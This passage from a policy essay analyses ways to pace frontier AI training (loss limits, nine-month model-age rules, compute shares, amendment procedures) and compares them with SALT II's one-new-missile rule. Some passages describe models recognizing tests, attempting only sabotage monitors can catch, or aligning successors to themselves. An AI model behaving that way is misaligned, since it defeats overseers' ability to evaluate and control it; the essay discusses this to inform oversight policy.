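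Two of the others would limit the pace without setting a FLOP cap. Under one, companies would have to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else, including private research on better models. Kokotajlo mentioned a looser split, with 80% for customers and 20% for research, in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Shares like these limit the growth of training only if total computing power doesn't grow. A company that quadrupled its chips could quadruple its research and stay within the rule, so regulators would have to tighten the shares as companies expanded.

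The other option limits which models a company may use to automate its own AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so the limit would rise automatically as models aged. If each generation helped to build the next, a company could take at most one such step every nine months, however many chips it had. Unlike a cap tied to the largest run, this limit isn't circular, and it doesn't require an estimate of g. But it doesn't restrict the size of each step, and inspectors would have to determine whether an employee was using a new model for AI research or for ordinary programming.

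## Changing the cap on evidence: what to measure, who decides, and what happens in a deadlock

A schedule written in advance depends on a forecast of how fast training methods will improve. The parties could avoid that forecast by agreeing on a condition and moving the limit only when developers meet it. The condition might be based on a measurement of what models can do, or on a safety milestone such as a reliable way to catch a model that deceives its developers. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and the agreement has to settle what happens if the parties disagree.

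### Pachocki's common limits

The best-known proposal of this kind came with the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from the single process of learning to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) an enormous body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness what this produces. If he is right, a model's skill at prediction is a reasonable measure of its general intelligence.

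The measure he uses is log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. For a test text of N tokens it is

**L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)**

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 41% would have a loss of about 0.90. If it gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69.

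Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to become less effective, and models to recognize more often that someone is testing them. He therefore wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

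The first limit could matter soon. OpenAI's loss was about 0.90 when it began to fall faster in February 2026. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured after that date, it would reach 0.70 around mid-2027, while the same fall would have taken about nine years at the earlier rate.

A loss limit solves part of the problem with a FLOP cap, because better pretraining methods don't loosen it. They only let developers reach it with less compute. A developer can also measure loss at intervals during a run and stop before crossing the limit. But as the compute needed falls, more developers will be able to cross it, and inspectors would still need a way to find them. A loss limit therefore can't replace chip monitoring, although inspectors could use it to decide what to look for.

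The number is hard to defend. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and dangerous abilities could appear before or well after it.

### Making the numbers comparable

Companies split text into tokens differently, so models with the same loss per token may not predict text equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a page into 250 tokens, and its model averages a loss of 0.90 per token. Another company's tokenizer splits the same page into 300 tokens, and its model averages 0.75. Both models have a total loss of 225, so they predict the page equally well, but the second appears much closer to a limit of 0.70 per token.

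The remedy is to divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and to give every company the same test text, since OpenAI and Anthropic have so far each used their own. OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim accepts that an adjustment is possible, but objects that a company proposing a common rule in good faith wouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needed adjusting. This objection is more about diplomacy than measurement, but it would still matter in a negotiation, because a rival that suspects a company chose the metric to suit itself will probably question everything else too.

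### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and said that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

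The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of his reply, lists the figures, with capability scores from an index called AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
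| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large on this index. For comparison, Lifland (2026) notes in a LessWrong post, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, that Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and an unreleased one scores 186.3, a gap of about seven points.

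These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. They are still relevant to a loss limit, even though loss has been falling again since early 2026, because the limit would again hold pretraining roughly constant. Developers would put their effort into everything that comes after pretraining, which was enough for large gains between 2023 and late 2025.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can change a model's measured loss without changing much else, by adjusting the training data or the test format. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model because it rewards results, and the model can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend. As Lorica reports, Kaplan also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

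The third drawback is the most serious, because it means a loss limit might make the remaining progress riskier as well as failing to stop it. How serious it is depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve models whose pretraining stays at today's level, and nobody has measured that.

### Using several measures

According to oaoage, Kaplan would track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep supporting outside evaluators. Kaplan describes the present evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is still no reliable science of alignment.

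Some of these measurements already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The reported figures are closer than loss to what people worry about, but they describe a company rather than a model, so an inspector couldn't use them to decide whether a particular training run was legal.

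Several measures are harder to game than one, but the parties then have to decide how to combine them. If there are three measures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm at any review, and their errors are independent, a limit that applies when any one of them gives a warning will be triggered falsely at 27% of reviews. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but if each measure detects a real danger 80% of the time, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. Parties that agreed on every measurement could still disagree about this rule, because it determines which kind of mistake they will make more often.

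### The AI Futures Project's verdict

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the group behind Plan A, examined a simple version of the OpenAI proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Under this version, companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

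Larsen and colleagues think some of the known problems are minor. Pachocki had listed four himself, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the unknown floor on loss. Text is never perfectly predictable, so there is a minimum loss that no model can get below, and nobody knows what it is. If the floor is 0.6, a fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.7 removes two thirds of the possible improvement. If it is 0.4, the same fall removes only two fifths. Larsen and colleagues reply that a third party could fairly easily make a shared test, and that the floor matters only for deciding when to slow down, which they think should happen now.

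Larsen and colleagues worry more about gaming. Companies normally want their models' loss to look as low as possible, but under a limit they would want it to look high. The researchers imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once for legitimate reasons.

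In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says that it is surely easy to raise a model's loss while barely affecting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the number would be trivial, but thinks that most other plausible metrics are easier to game. Both can be right. FLOP are fairly hard to game by comparison, because although a developer can hide a training run, an honest count of 10^25 operations can't come to 10^24.

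The limit would also create an algorithmic overhang, since companies would keep discovering better methods that they couldn't fully use and that a rival could steal. Larsen and colleagues accept this drawback because almost every way of slowing AI has a similar one, and because the delay is valuable in itself. A loss limit would cause somewhat less overhang than a limit on all capabilities because it would let post-training continue, but this is also its main gap. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted pretraining research.

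### What would count as reaching the milestone

Most of the debate has been about the metric, but the condition for lifting the limit may be harder to write. A "successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is a type of tool, so to make it a milestone, the parties would have to choose a test, a pass mark and someone to run the test.

Suppose they require a monitor that misses fewer than 1% of attempts at sabotage. If testers planted about 300 attempts and the monitor caught every one, they could claim this with 95% confidence. But the claim holds only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and Pachocki himself expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested. A model that suspected a test might attempt only crude sabotage that monitors catch, and running more trials would not fix that.

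Stein-Perlman goes further, objecting that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. If he is right, a developer that took the milestone seriously would be stuck at the limit indefinitely. This is a fair criticism of the word "milestone", but people who think training is dangerous may see an indefinite wait as the right result. The greater risk is probably that companies under commercial pressure will accept a weak test because a strong one doesn't exist.

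Lifland and colleagues would prefer, in the long run, to regulate risk directly. Under the most ambitious option in their August 2026 plan, independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. Their example is a 1% existential risk per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year, so they surely don't mean it as a comfortable level. The advantage of limiting risk is that a company gains room under the limit by becoming safer, for example by choosing an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to control. The disadvantage is that the estimates are subjective, and they concede that this makes the scheme vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

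### Nine-month-old models

The rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research avoids most of these arguments about measurement. Lifland and colleagues want it to slow any takeoff and to delay the time when AI systems can sabotage research or align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

In early December 2026 the rule would have allowed only models that finished training by early March. That would have excluded most of the models OpenAI trained after its loss began to fall faster.

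An age limit also responds to the pace of progress without anyone measuring it. If the best models gain 10 index points a year, the newest permitted research model is 7.5 points behind the frontier, and at 30 points a year it is 22.5 points behind. The rule therefore becomes stricter when progress speeds up, whereas a FLOP cap becomes looser.

The drawback is a different kind of overhang. The more capable model already exists and may be serving customers, so a company that broke the rule could start using it for research the same day. The faster the progress, the more the company would gain by doing so. Because auditors would have to see what employees ask the newest models to do, the rule is most useful inside a country that can put auditors in its companies. Rival governments would find it harder to verify than a limit on training, because satellites cannot show which model a researcher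 is using.

The same plan also uses capability measurements in its option for dividing a company's computing power between customers, safety work and everything else. Lifland and colleagues recommend that the government measure the best models with an index such as Epoch AI's and adjust the required shares accordingly. Some of the tests would be private, to make them harder to game. A wrong measurement would do limited damage here, because it would change a percentage, not decide whether a model may exist.

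### Who may change the number

Larsen and colleagues note that the OpenAI proposal doesn't name an adjudicator. Proposals for FLOP limits usually do, although their procedures vary widely.

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body coordinates the restrictions and their verification, and an executive council governs the agreement. The council's first members are the United States and China. The parties can change the FLOP thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and the draft requires only a small number of them to approve a change so that the council can respond quickly. While the council has two members, a majority requires both, so each can block any change that needs the council's approval unless the other has a casting vote.

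If the council expands, keeping the unanimity rule would give every new member a veto. Under majority voting, two members out of three could outvote the United States or China on a matter that both countries regard as vital, and neither would be likely to accept that.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on an expert panel that advises regulators. Experts can recognize a gain in efficiency sooner than diplomats. Their advice makes it more awkward for a government to ignore the evidence, but it doesn't settle a disagreement between governments.

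The European Union has the most detailed procedure, although its 10^25 FLOP figure is a reporting threshold, not a cap. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make this necessary. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change through a delegated act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the change, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect.

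In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest using this power through regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups continuing their assessment in between. They say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before reasoning models changed how developers use computation. This is a good argument for fixed review dates, since a regulator that waits for an obvious reason to act may wait too long.

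| Procedure | Grounds for a change | Who decides | Votes needed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Better algorithms and data, uncertainty about what scale is dangerous | Executive council | In effect, both the United States and China | As fast as the two can agree |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | For example, a model that matches earlier performance with less computation | Regulators, on an expert panel's advice | The panel only advises | Meant to be quick |
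| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | Technological developments | European Commission | None in favor, but Parliament or the Council can block | Three to six months after the Commission acts |
| Erben and colleagues | Whether the threshold still identifies the most advanced models | The Commission, after reviews by regulators and experts | Reviewers only advise | At regular intervals |

The grounds for changing a cap matter because the same evidence can lead to opposite changes. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against using one to track a particular level of capability over time. If the largest training runs keep growing, regulators who follow this advice will raise the threshold. Scher and colleagues want to keep models below a dangerous level however capable the most advanced models become, so better algorithms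 are a reason to lower their threshold. An agreement that only told an expert panel to "keep the cap up to date" would leave the panel to make a political choice between these aims.

Someone has to start the European procedure, but it then moves quickly because one institution can act unless the others organize to stop it. That arrangement would be difficult to copy in a treaty between rivals. Mistakes in setting the European reporting threshold also have less serious consequences than mistakes in setting a training cap. A company that crosses the threshold can argue that its model doesn't have the capabilities the law is concerned with, whereas crossing a training cap is a violation.

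### When the parties can't agree

When each side has a veto, the agreement's procedure for making changes matters less than its default, which is what happens under the text if the parties agree on nothing. A government will vote for a change only if it prefers the result to the default, so any government that likes the default can get it by refusing to negotiate.

Suppose two governments meet to review a cap of 10^24 FLOP after two years, during which training methods have become three times as efficient each year. The cautious government wants effective compute to stay at its starting level, while the ambitious one wants it to be 30 times that level. For simplicity, assume each government cares only about the ratio between the level it gets and the level it wants, and dislikes a level ten times too high as much as one ten times too low. If the agreement lapses, developers will train with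 10^26 FLOP, which is 900 times the starting level of effective compute because methods are now nine times as efficient.

| Default | Effective compute after 2 years, relative to the start | How far from what the cautious government wants | How far from what the ambitious government wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap stays at 10^24 | 9× | 9× too high | 3.3× too low |
| The cap falls by two thirds each year | 1× | Exactly right | 30× too low |
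| The agreement lapses | 900× | 900× too high | 30× too high |

If the cap stays, the two governments will be deadlocked, because any cut moves effective compute further from the ambitious government's target and any increase moves it further from the cautious government's. The deadlock favors the ambitious government, since the permitted effective compute keeps rising. It ends only after about three years, when effective compute passes 30 times its starting level and both governments want a cut. By the end of year four, effective compute is 81 times its starting level, and the ambitious government would accept any cut that left it at 11 times or more. The first reduction therefore comes late and may leave effective compute above the level the cautious government wanted. If the ambitious government's target rises more than threefold a year, the deadlock never ends.

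This result depends on the cap's unit. When a limit on loss stays where it is, better pretraining methods don't loosen it, so the default favors the cautious side, except for what developers gain through post-training. It may also favor whoever is behind. Suppose two companies have agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 until both accept that a new monitoring tool works. If one has reached 0.70 and the other is still at 0.75, the second has a reason to keep calling the evidence insufficient until it catches up. An independent adjudicator would help more with this problem than a better metric would.

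An automatic fall favors the cautious government, which gets what it wants by doing nothing. A rule that let either government lower the cap alone, but required both to raise it, would have the same effect. The ambitious government can only respond by leaving, and in this example it is indifferent between leaving and staying, since it ends up a factor of 30 from its goal either way. The drafters would therefore have to choose the rate carefully. If they divide the cap by six each year because they expected g to be 6, effective compute falls to a quarter of its starting level, and the ambitious government would rather leave. But the cautious government also finds this cap too low, and would accept raising effective compute to as much as four times its starting level. A default that is too strict for everyone can therefore give both governments a reason to negotiate, provided they reach a deal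 before one of them leaves.

A lapse seems to offer the strongest incentive to compromise. Both governments prefer any level between 1 and 30 to having no agreement, except that the ambitious government is indifferent at exactly 1. But the cautious government has more to lose, and so more reason to give way, because a lapse would leave it a factor of 900 from its goal. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics, is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the default. In this example, with gains measured on a logarithmic scale, that outcome is 30, the level the ambitious government wanted.

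A lapse therefore favors the side that fears an unrestricted race less, which may be the government that takes the danger less seriously or the one that expects to win. A cautious government with a large lead in chips might bargain better than one would expect from these numbers. Both sides also have a reason to pretend they do not need the agreement, and if either misjudges the other, a dispute about one number ends the whole agreement.

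Because governments can usually withdraw from a treaty, the threat of a lapse also applies under the other two defaults. A cap that falls more slowly than methods improve might survive it. If each year the cap halves and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute reaches 2.25 times its starting level after two years. That is a little more than the cautious government wanted and a factor of 13 below the ambitious government's goal, though the ambitious government should still prefer this outcome to a lapse. After a little over six and a half years, the cap would reach 10^22 FLOP, which a cluster of 16 chips can exceed in a week, so the governments would have to agree on something else before then.

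## SALT II's rule of one new missile type

American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s also had to decide how much improvement to allow. SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A few years later, the two governments disagreed about whether a certain Soviet missile counted as new.

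Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, according to the reference page *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never approved the treaty, so it never became legally binding, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

### The numerical limits

The main limits in the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* are nested. Several of them concern MIRVs, which are warheads carried on a single missile that can each be aimed at a different target.

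| Ceiling for each side | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 | Launchers for ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers, and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
| 1,320 | Launchers for MIRVed missiles, MIRVed missiles carried by aircraft, and heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | The same, without the bombers |
| 820 | Launchers for MIRVed ICBMs only |

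Summaries of the treaty give different dates for the drop to 2,250, probably because the text contains two. The lower ceiling applied from January 1, 1981, and each side had to start dismantling its surplus by then but had until December 31, 1981, to finish. The cut would have fallen on the Soviet Union. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance put the American total at 2,150, already below the new ceiling, according to a Soviet record of talks in March 1977 published by the Wilson Center (1977).

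Within these ceilings each side could choose its own mix of weapons, and Article X allowed modernization and replacement unless another article forbade them. Article IV contained the main restriction on new missiles.

### When an improved missile became a new one

Paragraph 9 of Article IV barred each side from flight-testing or deploying any type of ICBM that had not flown by May 1, 1979, except for one new type of light ICBM. The new missile could be no heavier than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed, in either launch-weight (the weight of the whole fueled missile) or throw-weight (the weight of its warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and its decoys). Engineers could still design as many new missiles as they liked, because the ban began with flight tests, which the other side could observe.

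The negotiators defined "new" in statements attached to the treaty, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979). A missile was a new type if it differed from the existing ones in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%

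Suppose an existing missile had a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. Its owner could change that to anything from 950 to 1,050 kilograms, but at 1,060 the missile would count as a new type, even if nothing else had changed. The comparison was always with missiles that had flown by May 1979, so a country couldn't measure each change from the one before and add 28% through five successive increases of 5%.

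As an exception, each side could remove warheads or decoys from a missile, and some propellant along with them, without using up its one new type, even if the missile became more than 5% lighter.

The permitted new type didn't exist yet, so it needed its own baseline. From the first launch, its owner couldn't change the number of stages or the propellant. The length, diameter and weights could still change until the 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. From then on, each had to stay within 5% of its value on that launch. The values on the last twelve of the launches up to that point also had to be within 10% of one another, probably to stop a country from using one unusual flight to set a convenient baseline. Each side had to tell the other the dates of the first launch and of the launch that set the baseline.

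SALT II's definition of a new missile type left out accuracy and the explosive power of warheads, so both sides could keep improving these without creating a new type. Better guidance can let a missile destroy a hardened target that an older one would miss. A ban on mobile ICBM launchers appeared only in a separate protocol due to expire at the end of 1981.

### Limits on warheads and silos

A ceiling on launchers does little to limit warheads if each missile can carry more and more of them. A force of 820 MIRVed ICBMs carries 4,920 warheads at six per missile and 8,200 at ten. Article IV therefore limited each existing type of ICBM to the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test by May 1, 1979. This was four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven but had never been deployed with more than three, and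 the United States promised to keep it at three. The new type could carry at most ten, and no more than it had carried in tests by the time its baseline was set.

Further rules made it harder to prepare for extra warheads in secret. Each time a missile went through the maneuvers for releasing a warhead, that counted as one warhead, even if nothing was released. Existing MIRVed missiles couldn't carry warheads lighter than the lightest they had already flown with, because lighter warheads would have left room for more. On existing types of missile with a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight.

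The treaty also limited how far each side could enlarge its silos. SALT I, the agreement of 1972, had allowed silo dimensions to grow by no more than 10 to 15%. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (Heritage Foundation, 1978) explains that it was unclear whether this applied to one dimension or both. A silo that is 15% deeper and 15% wider has about 52% more volume. SALT II instead capped the increase in volume at 32%, measured from the silo's size in May 1972 or when it entered service, whichever was later. Increasing the diameter alone by 15% adds almost exactly that much volume, since 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.32.

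Silo limits had already failed to stop missiles from getting larger. After SALT I, the Soviet Union replaced the SS-11 (69 cubic meters) with the SS-19 (about 100 cubic meters), which fit into silos that stayed within the 15% limit. American negotiators had failed to get an agreed definition of a heavy missile and had put their own in a unilateral statement, which the Soviet Union never accepted. These gaps in SALT I help explain why SALT II limited the missiles as well as the silos.

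### Why the negotiators settled on one

The Carter administration first asked for much more. In March 1977, Vance proposed deep reductions and limits on the quality of weapons, according to an official history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). He also offered to give up the MX, a planned large American ICBM, if the Soviet Union accepted limits on its heavy missiles. The Soviets refused the package.

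Vance reported that in April 1978 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tentatively agreed to let each side choose whether its one exempt missile carried several warheads. In another *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, dated April 21, Vance wrote that Gromyko would now accept a ban only if the exempt missile had a single warhead.

By July the two governments had put forward half a dozen versions, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their Geneva meeting records.

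| Proposal for new ICBMs | Result for the United States | Result for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American: none through 1980 | No new missile until the ban ends | No new missile until the ban ends |
| American: one through 1985, with one or more warheads | The MIRVed missile it wants | The single-warhead missile it wants |
| Soviet: one, with a single warhead | A missile it has no use for | The missile it wants |
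| Soviet: none through 1985 | No new missile | No new missile |
| American compromise: test one through 1985, deploy none | Can develop its missile | Can develop its missile |
| Soviet reply: test and deploy one, with one or more warheads | The missile it wants | The missile it wants |

By mid-1978 Moscow was offering a complete ban through 1985 (fourth row), although the usual account is that Washington wanted a complete ban and Moscow refused. Vance called the offer constructive, but used it to argue for his own ban, which would have ended in 1980. The Soviet offer was less generous than it looked, because the Soviet Union had deployed several new ICBMs over the previous decade and the United States had deployed none. A freeze would have left the United States with the older missiles. Still, the offer shows that each government was willing to give up new missiles when the terms suited it.

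The treaty adopted the rule in the last row. In return, Gromyko asked the United States to accept Soviet positions on the Backfire bomber, the number of cruise missiles per aircraft and the timing of reductions. Vance had just insisted on no limit on cruise missiles per bomber, but the final treaty set an average of 28. Gromyko also ruled out any limit on new types of submarine-launched missile, and the treaty has no such limit. This left the United States free to build the Trident II and the Soviet Union free to build the missile for its Typhoon submarine.

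The two sides also argued over the 5% margin. The Soviet side wanted to be able to shrink an existing missile by up to 20% without creating a new type. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* shows that the United States refused in February 1979 because so many new designs could then pass as modified versions of the SS-17, SS-18 or SS-19. A missile 20% shorter and 20% narrower has only about half the volume of the original. The United States got its way on the margin, but the final definition of a new type omits the restrictions it had also wanted on changes to individual stages and to the device that releases the warheads.

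### The Senate's doubts

At the 1979 hearings, the administration presented SALT II as one step in a longer process. Officials told the Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet Union had rejected deeper cuts, which the administration hoped to get in SALT III, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*. Both liberals and conservatives attacked the treaty. Kaiser (1979), in *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*, reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown faced harsher questions in the Armed Services Committee, where critics suggested the treaty was unfair to the United States.

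Neither government had promised to stop improving its weapons. In a speech quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, Vance said that necessary modernization "must and will move forward." This was a sensible assurance to give senators who feared falling behind, but it suggests that the administration didn't expect the new-type rule to prevent it from building any missile it needed.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did not oppose SALT II, but it gave the sharpest warning about the new-type rule. In its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979), the committee concluded that American agencies could check most of the numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence. Limits on quality were far harder to monitor, though most were still manageable. The committee also found that some provisions were imprecise because both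 governments wanted to protect their own weapons programs, and it expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity as far as it could. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, the administration welcomed the report as proof that the treaty was verifiable. That was a fair reading of the report's overall conclusion, but it left out the warning about ambiguity, which mattered most for the new-type rule.

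### The Standing Consultative Commission

Disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up in December 1972 to handle questions about SALT I. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. Under SALT II the commission would also consider ambiguous situations, receive information that either side volunteered, keep an agreed count of weapons and discuss amendments. It could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed, because it had no judge and took no votes.

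The commission met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that this privacy made the exchanges fairly candid, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He admitted that it fit badly with the American preference for openness. The commission was then in its sixteenth session.

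The commission had some success with SALT I. In 1976 the Soviet Union had fallen behind in dismantling old launchers, and it admitted this in the commission before the Americans raised it. It also agreed not to begin sea trials of more missile submarines until it caught up. The State Department later said it had caught up. The Intelligence Committee credited American pressure in the commission with halting an expansion of Soviet concealment.

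Both governments could count launchers, and they agreed on what dismantling one meant. But a dispute about whether a missile was new would depend on measurements that only its owner knew precisely.

### The SS-24 and the SS-25

The United States chose the ten-warhead MX as its one new type. In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a roughly similar missile, which Americans called the SS-24, and it later declared this missile its one new type, in 1984 according to Gertz (1986). Early in 1983 the Soviet Union also began testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with one warhead. Soviet officials described it as a modernized SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The Reagan administration called it a second new type, which the treaty forbade.

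The SS-13 was an old missile to modernize, but the Soviet Union had few alternatives. The treaty specifically prohibited it from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16, its newer single-warhead missile.

President Reagan made the charge formally in a January 1984 report to Congress, which raised seven concerns about Soviet compliance with arms agreements. The Reagan Library's summary (1984) lists the second new ICBM and the encryption of test data among them. Opinion outside the government was less settled. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the treaty's definition imprecise and reported that some analysts thought a loophole might allow the missile.

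The public argument centered on throw-weight. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) gives both sides' positions. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted margin. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had estimated the SS-13's throw-weight too low and the SS-25's too high.

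For Akhromeyev to be right, the American estimates would have to be badly wrong. If the Americans put the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150, the true figures would have to be something like 120 and 126 to bring the ratio down to 1.05. Each estimate would be off by a sixth or more, in opposite directions. That isn't impossible, especially for a missile from the 1960s, but both errors would have to favor the American case.

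A smaller difference would have been much harder to prove. If American analysts could estimate each missile's throw-weight to within about 10%, and the errors were independent, the ratio of the two missiles' throw-weights would be uncertain by about 14%. The analysts could then have shown that a 50% increase broke the rule, but not that a 10% increase did.

The negotiators could have reduced this problem by recording the properties of every existing missile in the treaty, but the database they agreed on covered only the numbers of weapons. A 5% margin means little without an agreed starting value. The Soviet Union wouldn't disclose its missiles' specifications, so American agencies had to estimate both weights by observing test flights and from telemetry, the performance data a missile radios to the ground during a test.

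The Soviet position in 1978 also supports the American case. Soviet negotiators asked that year for an exemption for a planned single-warhead missile, which they would hardly have needed if they could have presented it as an improved SS-13. However, the records of those talks don't identify that missile as the SS-25, and the two sides had not yet agreed on the definition.

### Encrypted test data

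A test missile typically sent telemetry on 40 to 60 channels, and the Soviet Union had encoded some of them since the mid-1970s. American negotiators sought to ban only encoding that impeded verification of the treaty, because they thought the Soviets would never accept a complete ban.

Even that took months. At one point the Soviets claimed that telemetry had nothing to do with verification. In December 1978 Vance reported that Gromyko had suggested letting the Standing Consultative Commission take up any disputes about encoding. The next day Vance told Gromyko that a Soviet practice of July 29 would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. He did not contradict this, according to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. The governments later confirmed that telemetry was relevant to verification, but they never defined how much encoding was too much.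 American officials admitted in 1979, and again under Reagan, that deciding this was a matter of judgment.

Soviet encoding increased sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American SALT II delegation, thought it increased because Washington had made clear that it would never ratify the treaty. Officials said encoding was most extensive on the SS-25. A critic's analysis in the Congressional Record put it at 95 to 100% for both new missiles. The Soviet government said it had stayed within the treaty.

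The two American charges are in tension, because if the Soviet Union encoded nearly all the telemetry, American analysts had less evidence for their estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight. They could still watch the flights. According to Gertz, they had more than 20 to study by early 1986 and concluded from them that the SS-25 was a completely different missile from the SS-13. But the Soviet Union controlled much of the best evidence. It could have settled the matter by releasing the data, and its refusal counts against it, though armed forces also have ordinary reasons to keep such figures secret.

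### The American decision of 1986

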